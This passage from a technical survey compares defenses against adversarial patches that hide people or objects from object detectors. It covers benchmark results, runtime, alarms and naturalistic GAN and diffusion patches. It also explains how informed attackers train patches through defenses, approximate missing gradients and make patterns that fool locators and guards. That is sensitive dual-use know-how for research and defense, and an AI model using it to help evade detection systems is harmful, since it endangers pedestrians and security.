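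PAD probably makes this worse by blacking out any region that is more than half masked. If the Segment Anything Model segments a person as one region of 12,000 pixels, PAD leaves the person visible when the rough mask covers 5,900 of them. When the mask covers 6,100, PAD blacks out the whole person and the detector misses them.

PAD still helped in the printed-patch test by Ma and colleagues. It cut the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the person from 99% to 39% indoors and from 100% to 21% in shade. With PAD, Faster R-CNN missed the person in at most 11% of frames.

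Over-masking is also common on digital images, where it mostly doesn't show up in AP. *False Positives Matter* counts an image as noticeably over-masked if the wrongly marked pixels amount to more than 10% of the correctly marked ones. The table shows the results on INRIA Person for a patch that looks like a flower.

| Defense | Erased pixels that weren't patch | Images noticeably over-masked | Patches found |
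|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 3.4% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| PAD | 61.5% | 87.5% | 55.2% |
| NutNet | 63.6% | 99.7% | 85.4% |
| SATED | 1.4% | 1.0% | 84.8% |

Most of what PAD and NutNet erased was ordinary image content, including faces and shop windows. Erasing it often has little effect on the detection score, because a person detector can usually find someone whose face is missing. But investigators can't use an image with the face erased to identify the person.

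A defense can sometimes lower the detection score too. The flower patch cut the DETR detector's score from 94.8 to 90.8, and NutNet then lowered it to 77.8. In the clean-image tests by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet lowered AP by 3.3 points on average and DIFFender by 6.2, while Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, all trained on examples of patches, barely lowered it.

SATED erases so little because it checks whether each suspicious area fits its surroundings before marking it. It still missed about a third of the patches of another type. It also needs three large models for every image, one to reason about the scene, one to outline the patch and one to repaint it.

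### Running time and video

A camera that records 25 frames per second leaves a defense 40 milliseconds to process each frame. The times below are from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which used images of 416 by 416 pixels. The last column shows how long each defense would take to process one minute of the camera's video, or 1,500 frames.

| Defense | Time per image | Time for one minute of video |
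|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 44 ms | 1.1 minutes |
| Ad-YOLO | 62 ms | 1.6 minutes |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 1.8 minutes |
| Z-Mask | 417 ms | 10 minutes |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | 11 minutes |
| Gradient smoothing | 832 ms | 21 minutes |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | 1.4 hours |
| DIFFender | 12.2 s | 5.1 hours |
| PAD | 32.1 s | 13.4 hours |

None of them keeps up with every frame, though Segment and Complete comes close, and a faster processor might let the top three do so. Masking and filling also have to finish before the detector can run on the repaired image, so their delays add to the detector's. At 100 kilometers per hour, a car travels about two meters while NutNet processes a frame and almost 900 meters while PAD does. Ma and colleagues measured more than a minute per image for PAD, so its speed depends on the setup, but it is too slow for live video either way.

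If a detector is too slow to check every frame, the system can check only some of them. NAPGuard would keep up with one frame per second, but Jedi would not. At that rate, a patch on a pedestrian who crosses the view in five seconds would still appear in about five of the checked frames. A car, however, can travel a long way in the second between checks.

Investigators who already know which ten seconds of a recording matter could still use PAD, which takes a little over two hours to process those 250 frames.

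### Raising an alarm instead

An alarm can add almost no delay to detection. Xiang and Mittal ran their second model alongside YOLOv4 on two graphics processors, and the whole system took 54.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 54.0 for YOLOv4 alone. On one processor it would take about 103 milliseconds. When the system raises an alert, it makes no prediction for that image, and Xiang and Mittal suggest that a driverless car could hand control back to the driver.

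They tuned the system to raise false alerts on fewer than 1% of clean images. A camera running at 25 frames per second produces 90,000 frames per hour, so a 1% rate would mean 900 false alerts an hour. They point out that checking fewer frames reduces this number. Raising the alert threshold does too, but then the system can guarantee protection for fewer objects.

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) test whether the detector still works near a suspicious spot. They insert a small pattern called a canary, which the detector should recognize, close to one of its candidate boxes. If the detector fails to report the canary correctly, the system raises an alert. A hiding patch tends to suppress nearby detections, so it is likely to suppress the canary too. The defense can randomly change the canary's position and design, so the attacker needs a patch that hides the person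 but leaves every possible canary detectable. The canary can cover a real object, which might lower accuracy on clean images.

The most complete published design for an alarm that a person has to act on comes from a shop. Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023), in *X-Detect*, defend a smart shopping cart whose camera recognizes products. A thief might put a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the cart registers a carton of milk. X-Detect classifies the product in two other ways and raises an alert if the result differs from the detector's:

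- It cuts the product out of its background and compares distinctive points on it with ten reference pictures of each product.
- It blurs, sharpens, darkens and otherwise alters the scene, runs the detector on each version and adds up the probabilities for each product.

The alert shows staff the matching points on the most similar reference picture and the detector's answer for each altered scene, so they can see that the cart registered milk while the bottle matched a picture of wine. Hofman and colleagues wanted staff to have this evidence because a false accusation of theft is costly for a shop.

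Hofman and colleagues recorded 1,700 videos with 17 printed patches and tested X-Detect on the attacks that succeeded. When the attacker knew the detector, adding up the probabilities from both methods caught 92% of these attacks with no false alarms. Comparing reference pictures alone caught 98% but raised false alarms on 30% of harmless videos. To save computation, another version runs that comparison only if the altered scenes suggest an attack, and it caught 88%. They recommend this version to shops that care most about their customers, and the more sensitive versions to shops that care most about revenue. Against patches that transferred from a different kind of detector, the two versions that combine the methods did raise false alarms on 2% to 4% of harmless videos.

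X-Detect needs a bounding box, so it can catch a wrong label but not a hidden person. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) extends Ad-YOLO for moving robots, with separate detections for the patch and the object under it. These detections could serve as an alarm for hiding attacks, but the attack tests during navigation took place in a simulator.

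### What to send to the person

An operator who sees only the repaired picture can't tell whether the defense erased a patch or a face. A useful alarm would include the original frame with the suspicious region outlined, the detector's boxes and scores with and without the mask, and a note of what changed. In the example with the woman and the board, masking raises her score from 0.14 to 0.81, and that jump is the strongest evidence of an attack. Other changes are harder to interpret.

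| After masking the region | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| A person appears | The pattern was hiding them |
| A box disappears | The pattern had created a false object, or the mask covered a real one |
| Scores shift slightly | The region is harmless, like the man's scarf |
| Nothing changes | The region is harmless, part of the patch is still there, or the mask swallowed the whole object |

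If the system calls a person, that person has to look at the frame, since a visible patch can reveal the object it hides even if the detector never detects that object.

No published design seems to send all of this. X-Detect comes closest, and SATED writes a short explanation of why it flagged each region. No published trial appears to have had operators receive such alarms and decide what to do. Hofman and colleagues measured whether the alarms were right but didn't study how shop staff interpreted them.

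The choice between repair and alarm depends mostly on how soon someone has to act. A car can't wait for a person to study a frame, so it needs repair. It could reduce the risk of over-masking by keeping every box detected before or after the repair. If PAD blacks out a pedestrian whom the detector had already found, the first box still makes the car brake. However, this also keeps false objects created by an appearing attack.

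The shopping cart can use an alarm alone, since it only has to stop the sale until someone checks the bottle. A guarded building would probably need both an alarm and a repaired frame, so the system can keep tracking the person while a guard looks at the original. Calling a person also has limits, because real attacks are rare, operators can check only so many frames, and an attacker can set off alarms on purpose.

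## Testing the defenses side by side and against an informed attacker

Repairing an image and raising an alarm both depend on finding the patch, and most of the evidence that a defense can find it comes from the defense's own developers. Developers tested on different patches, detectors and photographs, so their scores are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defenses on the same images, then attacked the detection defenses again using knowledge of how they work.

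### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark covers nine detection defenses and two certified ones. It uses the same 94,000 images used to retrain three of the defenses. Eight of the 13 attack methods ran against all 11 detectors, producing 88 patches, and the other five supplied six more. Zheng and colleagues pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 photographs from INRIA Person and COCO. In a hiding attack, every labeled person carries the patch.

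In the main test, the attackers had full access to the detector but ignored the defense. Three of the eight widely used attacks are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the pixels, and two are versions of a clothing texture. The averages probably give T-SEA and the clothing texture extra weight as a result.

The table shows AP for people under hiding attacks. The lowest AP is the worst result for any one attack on any one detector.

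| Defense | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | not given |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| Gradient smoothing | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

On clean images the detectors averaged 92.70, so NutNet recovered about three quarters of what the patches had cost them.

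### Why the worst case matters

The top three defenses' average scores are within 0.6 points of each other, but their worst-case scores are almost 15 points apart. The worst case is the better guide because a real attacker doesn't have to pick patches at random. They can get a copy of a common detector, try every known patch on it and print the one that works best.

The two measures can differ a lot. Gradient smoothing came fourth on average but scored only 29.55 against one of the patches. Z-Mask's lowest score was 6.43, against a patch on DDETR, a transformer-based detector. DDETR averaged 4.56 under attack without a defense, so Z-Mask gave almost no protection against that patch.

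Eight of the nine defenses scored lowest on the detector DDETR, and PAD scored lowest on CenterNet. Changing the detector might therefore help as much as adding a defense. With no defense, YOLOv7 averaged 65.14 under attack, which is higher than five of the nine defenses averaged over all detectors. Two defenses lowered YOLOv7's score under attack, NutNet to 63.66 and DIFFender to 56.53. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's score on clean images from 95.58 to 87.20.

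Zheng and colleagues also compared five patches of different shapes. They concluded that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. Their results support this only weakly. NAPGuard scored 78.54 on a square patch, 75.49 on a round one, 74.09 on a dog-shaped one and 77.36 on a cartoon figure. Its worst score by far was 52.21, on the cloak, which is a rectangle. All nine defenses did worst on the cloak, so its pattern or size probably matters more than its outline.

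NutNet and PAD both removed every false detection caused by the appearing attack that imitates a person. On five of the six detectors, the false detections scored slightly higher with Ad-YOLO than with no defense, because Ad-YOLO itself detected the patch as a person.

### Printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues photographed the 30 printed patches with a phone at three, six and nine meters, from angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and under five levels of light. The 540 frames come to 18 per patch, too few to cover every combination of conditions.

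The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 close up to about 85 at nine meters. The defenses did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, and AP there was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defenses.

Geometry probably explains much of this. A patch at nine meters fills a ninth as many pixels as it does at three, and a patch turned 60 degrees away appears half as wide. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that the defense works, because the patch has already lost much of its effect. A patch is hardest to defend against when the person wearing it is close to the camera and facing it.

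Apart from PAD, most defenses that did well on digital images also did well on printed patches. The test doesn't seem to have included printed patches designed to get past a defense.

### The comparison with certified defenses

Zheng and colleagues compared the nine detection defenses with *DetectorGuard* and *ObjectSeeker* under a narrower threat of one, two or three T-SEA patches. These are some of the AP scores for YOLOv3.

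| Defense | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| *ObjectSeeker* | 69.16 | 68.91 | not tested |
| *DetectorGuard* | 68.50 | 68.32 | not tested |

The best detection defenses scored about 18 points higher than the certified ones. The certified defenses lost less than half a point when a second patch appeared, but the computation *ObjectSeeker* needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

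These scores don't measure the protection that a certificate guarantees. NutNet's 87.42 was measured against attacks that didn't account for it, and an informed attacker could lower that score with no known limit. *ObjectSeeker*'s 69.16 is also a measured score, and the part guaranteed by its proof is smaller. A fairer comparison would set that guaranteed part against each detection defense's score under the strongest informed attack anyone can find.

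Certificates have another gap, which researchers have begun to close for image classifiers. Evaluators normally certify clean test images, but a deployed system receives images that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that the usual check with pairs of masks can never certify an image whose label a patch has changed. One of the masks covers the patch and restores the true label, so the masked images don't all get the same label as the whole image.

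Their method applies up to four masks at a time and follows different rules for images that seem clean and those that seem patched. On patched ImageNet photographs, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% for patches 16 pixels wide, where PatchCURE, the best earlier method, failed completely. The proof still assumes a limit on the patch's size.

### How an informed attacker trains a patch

An adaptive attack starts from the usual recipe for a patch and adds the defense to it:

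$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(D(A(x,\delta,t))),\, y\big) + \mu\, S\big(A(x,\delta,t)\big)\Big]$$

D is the whole defense, so the detector f receives the repaired image. S is the locator's suspicion score for the patch, and μ sets how much the attacker cares about being noticed. If μ is 0, only the final detections count, so a patch can succeed even if the locator marks it, as long as the detector still misses the person.

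Attackers can also limit the patch itself, for example to low contrast. It is hard to know beforehand which method will work best. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* tried three on its own defense, which masks strong contrasts:

| Attack on Faster R-CNN with the defense | AP, ordinary detector | AP, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
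| Optimize through the whole defense | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Add a penalty for strong contrasts | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Limit the patch to a narrow range of brightness | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Limiting the brightness was by far the most effective attack on the ordinary detector and the least effective on the adversarially trained one. Testing the adversarially trained detector with only that attack would have overestimated its AP by almost five points.

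All of this requires a derivative at every step, and many defenses contain steps that don't have a useful one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the standard remedy, which the developers of PatchZero also used: take the output from the real defense and the derivatives from a similar, smoother function. If the defense leaves most of the image alone, the attacker can simply pretend that it changes nothing:

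$$\nabla_x f(D(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } D(x)$$

For example, suppose a defense rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth, so a pixel of 0.62 becomes 0.6. Changing the pixel to 0.61 has no effect on the output, so the true derivative is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. But if the detector's score rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 of brightness around 0.6, the attacker can use that slope instead and lower the pixel in steps of 0.02. The first three steps have no effect, but the fourth brings the pixel to 0.54, which the defense rounds to 0.5, and the score drops by 0.2.

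Athalye and colleagues also showed how to attack defenses that make random choices or repeat a calculation many times. If a defense makes random choices, the attacker runs it several times and averages the derivatives, much as they would average over camera angles. If a defense repeats a calculation many times, the derivatives can shrink toward zero or become extremely large. The attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through the calculation by rewriting the problem in terms of images that the calculation leaves unchanged.

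An attacker can even do without derivatives. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's confidence scores. The attack makes several randomly altered versions of a patch, queries the detector for each one's score and moves the patch toward the versions that lower the score most. It also searches for a good position and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. On YOLOv5, it succeeded on 77.5% of images, with a median of 1,079 queries and a patch covering 8.3% of the image. Each patch targeted a single image and was tested without a defense, but the method would run in the same way with a defense in front of the detector.

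### The first patch defenses to fall

Gradient smoothing and Hayes's saliency method, often called digital watermarking, were among the first defenses against patches. Chiang and colleagues retested both in 2020 on the original papers' classifiers, placing the patch only in the corners of the image. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs the classifiers still labeled correctly.

| Patch width | Smoothing, attacker ignores it | Smoothing, attacker knows it | Hayes's method, attacker ignores it | Hayes's method, attacker knows it |
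|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Against the informed attacker both defenses were nearly useless, and Hayes's method did slightly better than smoothing at the two larger sizes.

Naseer and colleagues' informed attack failed against smoothing because it ignored the darkening step. Chiang and colleagues included that step when calculating derivatives. The darkening multiplies each pixel by a number that depends smoothly on its neighbors, so it has a usable derivative. The choice of blocks to keep doesn't, but Chiang and colleagues' attack worked anyway. Hayes's method had no such derivative for the attacker to use, but the attacker only had to pretend that the defense changed nothing.

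Developers' own tests have often been too weak in this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 defenses they chose from leading machine learning conferences, though nearly all had come with an adaptive test. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without changing it to fit their own. These defenses addressed faint changes to a whole image instead of patches, but developers of patch defenses can make the same mistakes.

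### Do hidden gradients protect PAD and DIFFender?

In the benchmark's adaptive tests, PAD was largely unaffected and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues explain PAD's result partly by the complexity of the Segment Anything Model, which makes it hard to calculate useful gradients. They attribute DIFFender's result to the randomness of its diffusion model.

Athalye and colleagues called this kind of protection obfuscated gradients and considered the protection false. They studied nine defenses from a 2018 conference whose developers claimed they could withstand informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and with the remedies above, the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, which leaves the gradients usable, and the researchers could not reduce their robustness below what the developers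 had claimed.

The benchmark's attack on PAD didn't try any of these remedies. According to Zheng and colleagues, gradients couldn't be traced through the Segment Anything Model, so they required the patch to resemble its surroundings in meaning and image quality. This requirement is a stand-in for PAD, so the attack doesn't target PAD itself. It also rules out what might be the easiest attack. PAD sometimes erases people along with patches, so an attacker could design a patch that causes this, and that patch wouldn't need to resemble its surroundings.

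The rounding, hot-pixel cutoff and cleanup filters that Jing and colleagues built into PAD do interfere with gradients, because a tiny change to one pixel usually doesn't change the final mask. But PAD returns the image unchanged outside the mask, and in that situation an attack that computes gradients as if the defense did nothing tends to work. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* used this method to attack Jedi and Segment and Complete, but did not test PAD.

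Slowness is a more practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues trained their adversarial clothes with 100 passes over 376 background images. PAD takes 32 seconds per image, so running it that many times would take two weeks on a single processor. An attack on DIFFender that averaged ten random runs per image would take about 53 days. Such delays put off a researcher with a dozen defenses to test, but an attacker with one target can rent more processors.

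DIFFender's resistance also matters less than it seems, because attackers don't need to adapt to it. One ordinary patch had already held its AP to 11.98, and its average AP was the lowest of the nine.

### Can a patch shed what Jedi and Z-Mask look for?

For Jedi and Z-Mask, Zheng and colleagues have a better argument, which is that a patch loses strength if it suppresses its entropy or over-activation. The entropy experiment by Tarchoun and colleagues supports this for Jedi. But for both defenses, as for Segment and Complete, DIFFender and NutNet, the benchmark repeated the adaptive attack from the defense's own paper, so those five tests were only as strong as the attacks the developers had thought of.

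*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* designed new attacks for several of these defenses. It placed each defense in front of a Faster R-CNN already adversarially trained against faint changes to the whole image. The table shows AP under attack from the standard patch of Thys and colleagues and from a larger one made for T-shirts.

| Defense in front of the detector | Standard patch | Larger T-shirt patch |
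|---|---|---|
| None | 55.46 | 9.59 |
| Segment and Complete | 55.46 | 9.01 |
| Gradient smoothing | 63.27 | 35.41 |
| Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 |
| NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 |
| Contrast masking (the paper's own defense) | 88.00 | 62.04 |

Segment and Complete added no protection and Jedi kept some of its value, both consistent with the benchmark. NAPGuard did better than Jedi on both patches. It is an ordinary trained network whose gradients an attacker can use, so the benchmark's explanation gives no reason to expect this. The attack on NAPGuard, a penalty added to the loss, may have been too weak. The researchers were also promoting their own defense, so they had some reason to test it less harshly than its rivals.

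The argument about entropy also assumes that the attacker has to fit a lot of influence into a small area. When a pattern covers most of the body, each part can be weaker. Zhang and colleagues found an attack success rate of 87.50% against Jedi in photographs of people wearing adversarial clothes, although they had not optimized the pattern against Jedi. Neither of these two papers tested Z-Mask.

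### What a sound test has to include

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no standard attack works against every defense, so a tester has to design one for each. Their advice and the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues suggest the following steps, with PAD as the example.

1. **Attack the complete defense.** The tester runs PAD in full on every training image and approximates only the steps that lack a derivative. The loss is the person's final score after PAD has repaired the image. A stand-in such as "the patch should resemble its surroundings" isn't enough, because a patch can meet it without hiding anyone.
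2. **Start simple and try several methods.** If the first attack fails, the tester changes the loss, the number of steps or the starting patch. At least one attack should use only the detector's scores. With PAD that would be slow: 1,079 queries at 32 seconds each take almost ten hours, and that covers a single image.
3. **Check that the attack itself works.** An informed attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defense, and one that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Success should also rise as the patch grows. If a patch that covers the whole person still fails to hide them, the attack is faulty and its failure says nothing in favor of the defense.
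4. **Report the strongest attack for each detector.** An average over attacks hides the one that a real attacker would choose. The score on clean images belongs beside it, since a defense can lower that too.

Independent researchers should be able to repeat the test, which requires the defense's code. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all 13 defenses they attacked. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of it from the paper. Their results for DIFFender may partly reflect that reconstruction.

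## Patterns made to look natural

A person can still catch an attacker whose patch gets past the locator. Most optimized patches have bright colors and strange shapes, so a guard might well stop someone carrying one. Some attackers therefore use a naturalistic patch, which has to look like something ordinary, such as a picture of a dog on a T-shirt. This requirement rules out most of the patterns they could otherwise use, including many of the strongest.

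### Fooling people and fooling locators

A pattern can look normal to people without getting past a locator, and vice versa. The low-contrast patch that got past contrast masking was a square of grayish tones that didn't resemble anything. A photograph of a dog looks ordinary to a passer-by, but a locator that measures fine detail may mark it because of the fur.

Whether people notice a pattern also depends on where it is. A picture of a dog looks normal on a T-shirt but odd on the roof of a truck. A locator responds to the pixels and, in some designs, to how well they fit the surrounding area.

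### Searching an image generator

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, restricted the attacker to pictures that an image generator can produce. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Their main generator, BigGAN, takes 120 numbers and a class, such as "dog", and returns a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker adjusts those 120 numbers instead of the picture's 49,152 color values:

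$$z \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\tau,\,\tau]}\big(z - \eta\,\nabla_z\,\mathcal{L}(G(z))\big)$$

Here z is the list of numbers, G is the generator and η is the step size. The loss 𝓛 combines the detector's confidence score for the person with the usual smoothness penalty. After each step, the clip function sets any number outside the range from −τ to τ to the nearest limit.

The limit τ controls the trade-off between strength and realism. The generator learned from numbers close to zero, so extreme values tend to produce distorted pictures. Hu and colleagues made five patches with different limits and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The patches that looked less natural lowered the detector's score more. They argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore ordinary variation. Their default limit was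 50, but the random numbers used to train such a generator almost never exceed 4, so in most of their tests the realism probably came more from the generator than from the limit.

The table shows their scores on INRIA Person. Each detector's own boxes on the clean images count as correct, so every detector would score 100 without a patch.

| Patch on the person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
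|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 72.66 | 64.74 | 61.54 |
| Dog, optimized on the detector under test | 12.06 | 8.67 | 42.47 |
| Dog, optimized on YOLOv4-tiny | 34.68 | 8.67 | 59.97 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 2.13 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

The dog patch was nearly as strong as the conventional patch when the attacker had access to the target detector, but it transferred less well to other detectors. The dog patch made for YOLOv4-tiny did hardly more damage to Faster R-CNN than a gray square.

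These results are for patches that face the camera squarely. When Hu and colleagues added rotation, blur, creases and partial covering together, YOLOv4-tiny scored 63 against the dog patch. Including the same changes in training lowered the score only to 60. Hu and colleagues suggest that the generator may be unable to produce a patch that withstands all of these changes.

Two groups of 24 people judged whether the patches looked natural. In one group, 8.3% called the patch of Thys and colleagues natural, compared with 66.7% and 75.0% for two of the GAN patches. In the other, everyone called a real photograph of a dog natural, and 62.5% said the same of a generated patch. The participants judged the pictures in isolation, which doesn't test whether a guard would notice a person wearing one.

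Hu and colleagues also printed a dog on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer about two meters from the camera, next to someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always found the person in the ordinary shirt, but it found the person in the dog shirt in 24% of cases in a laboratory and 43% on grass.

This kind of search doesn't require access to the detector's internals. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) searches a GAN's 128 input numbers with an evolution strategy, which tries out variations instead of calculating gradients. According to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), an attack called TnT used a GAN trained on flowers to fool image classifiers.

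### Steering a diffusion model with a text prompt

GANs tend to produce a limited variety of pictures, and attackers have to tune them carefully. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model to create an attack called DM-NAP. DIFFender and DisPatch use the same kind of generator for defense.

The attacker types a description and stores the picture that the model generates from it. In each round of training, the attacker adds noise to the stored picture, up to the halfway point of the model's noise scale, and the model removes the noise in three steps, guided by the same description. The attacker then pastes the result onto photographs of people and runs the detector on them. Finally, the attacker computes the gradient of the detector's score back through the three steps and uses it to adjust the stored picture.

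The description keeps the picture close to its subject, which Lin and colleagues found essential for a natural look. The fresh noise gives each round slightly different versions to improve, which helped the attack, but it probably also prevents fine patterns from contributing by destroying them. Lin and colleagues start from a generated picture because the model may not reproduce an arbitrary photograph well. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) used a similar approach and also reported more natural patches with competitive strength.

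### Borrowing a style from the scene

A pattern can also look ordinary by copying the style of something nearby. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach against image classifiers. The attacker picks a style that seems legitimate on the object, and the method hides large changes within that style, either on the object or in the background.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* applied the idea to whole vehicles and to object detectors. It treats the attack as photo editing. The researchers trained a ControlNet, an add-on that steers an image generator with extra inputs, to repaint a vehicle in a reference style. The reference comes from one of two places:

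- **The immediate surroundings.** The vehicle takes on the look of the pixels just around it, so its appearance has to change whenever it moves.
- **A common feature of the scene.** A language model that also handles images names something typical of the setting, such as grass for a rural road or water for a lake. All vehicles in that setting take on its look.

In the first stage of training, the ControlNet learns to copy the style while keeping the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, so that windows, edges and shadows stay in place. The second stage adds a loss that falls when the detector treats the vehicle as background. The colors drifted at this stage, because a new color could help fool the detector without affecting the style score much, so the researchers added a penalty to keep the colors near those from the first stage.

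The table shows AP for two detectors on COCO photographs and on aerial photographs from New Zealand. The attackers had full access to the detector.

| Attack | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, ViTDet | Aerial, Faster R-CNN | Aerial, ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| GAN patch of Hu and colleagues | 75.4 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| Method of Duan and colleagues, style of the surroundings | 64.7 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 84.1 |
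| Editing, style of the surroundings | 15.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| Editing, style of a scene feature | 16.6 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 11.1 |

The comparison with the patch is uneven because the editing method changes the vehicle's whole surface. But the edited pictures also transferred to other models. COCO pictures edited to fool Faster R-CNN cut YOLOv8's AP from 90.7 to 39.0. They also cut the accuracy of image-and-language models from 87.5% to 31.8% when the models were asked whether a vehicle was present.

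The evidence about human observers is weaker. Participants asked which method's result best matched the reference area chose the editing method in 53.1% of cases for the surroundings and 85.3% for scene features. But a car can match the reference and still look out of place. In the parking lots, the reference was a tree, and a car that looks like a tree may attract more attention than a plain one.

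Each pattern is also made for a single photograph. The method doesn't model the vehicle's 3D shape, so unlike textures made with 3D rendering, it doesn't specify how to paint the sides that the camera can't see. In a physical test, the edited pictures were projected onto 3D-printed models, and the detector's confidence fell clearly. The main experiments didn't include a patch locator. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with people instead of vehicles and matches their clothing to military color schemes.

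### How much the natural look costs the attacker

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues included two naturalistic patches, both showing dogs, one made with the GAN method and one with DM-NAP. Without a defense, AP for people was 73.48 with the GAN patch and 71.23 with the DM-NAP patch, compared with 33.89 with the patch by Thys and colleagues and 36.57 with T-SEA. The table shows how many points each defense added.

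| Defense | GAN dog | Diffusion dog | Patch of Thys and colleagues | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | −0.01 | +0.19 | +18.48 | +12.22 |
| Ad-YOLO | +2.00 | +0.93 | +23.45 | +19.73 |
| NAPGuard | +7.78 | +2.78 | +40.47 | +42.64 |
| DIFFender | −5.97 | +0.85 | +17.70 | +11.01 |
| NutNet | +7.02 | +10.09 | +38.43 | +31.46 |
| PAD | +9.67 | +13.36 | +34.47 | +36.98 |

The defenses gained little on the dogs partly because the dogs had lowered the detectors' scores less. The detectors averaged 92.70 on clean images, and the GAN dog cut that by about 19 points, compared with about 59 for the patch of Thys and colleagues. PAD recovered similar shares of the two losses, half for the dog and 59% for the Thys patch. Segment and Complete recovered none of the loss for the dog and 31% for the Thys patch.

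Segment and Complete's masks had an overlap of 0.07% with the GAN dog, so it missed the patch almost completely. NutNet's masks fit the GAN dog better than the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues, with overlaps of 38.9% and 20.8%, but their overlap with the diffusion dog was only 13.0%. The naturalistic patches clearly got past the locators trained on examples of patches, though PAD and NutNet still found them to some extent.

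These scores conflict with the benchmark's overall average AP without a defense, which Zheng and colleagues give as 30.74. The four patches in the table and a clothing texture average 51.9, so the other three of the eight main attacks would need negative scores to bring the average down to 30.74. With defenses, the averages do agree, and both are 76.5 for NutNet. The figure of 30.74 probably leaves out the naturalistic patches, in which case the benchmark overstates how much the defenses help on average. NutNet added about 25 points on these five patches, compared with 46 in the overall averages.

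Naturalistic patches may not always be weak. *NAPGuard* (2024), which introduced the locator of the same name, reports that a GAN-generated dog patch left an undefended YOLOv5 with an AP of 35.1, compared with 49.7 for the patch of Thys and colleagues. But the naturalistic patches in that test were a third wider, which gave them about 1.8 times the area. Size greatly affects how well these patches work. When Hu and colleagues reduced the scale of theirs from 0.2 to 0.1, the detector's score rose from 17 to 75.

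Tuning the patch to the detector may also matter. Hu and colleagues got scores between 9 and 42 when they optimized a dog patch on the detector they attacked, far below the benchmark's 73.48. A gray square gave scores between 62 and 74 in their tests. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the benchmark's dogs may have done little more than cover part of the person. An attacker who spent more time on tuning could probably do better.

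### Fine detail or unfamiliar data?

Researchers disagree about why locators miss naturalistic patches. One explanation concerns high-frequency content, the fine detail in an image. Any image is a sum of brightness waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to ones that reverse at every pixel. A row of pixels with the values 100, 200, 100, 200 is an average of 150 plus a wave of height 50 at the highest frequency. A soft shadow consists mostly of broad waves.

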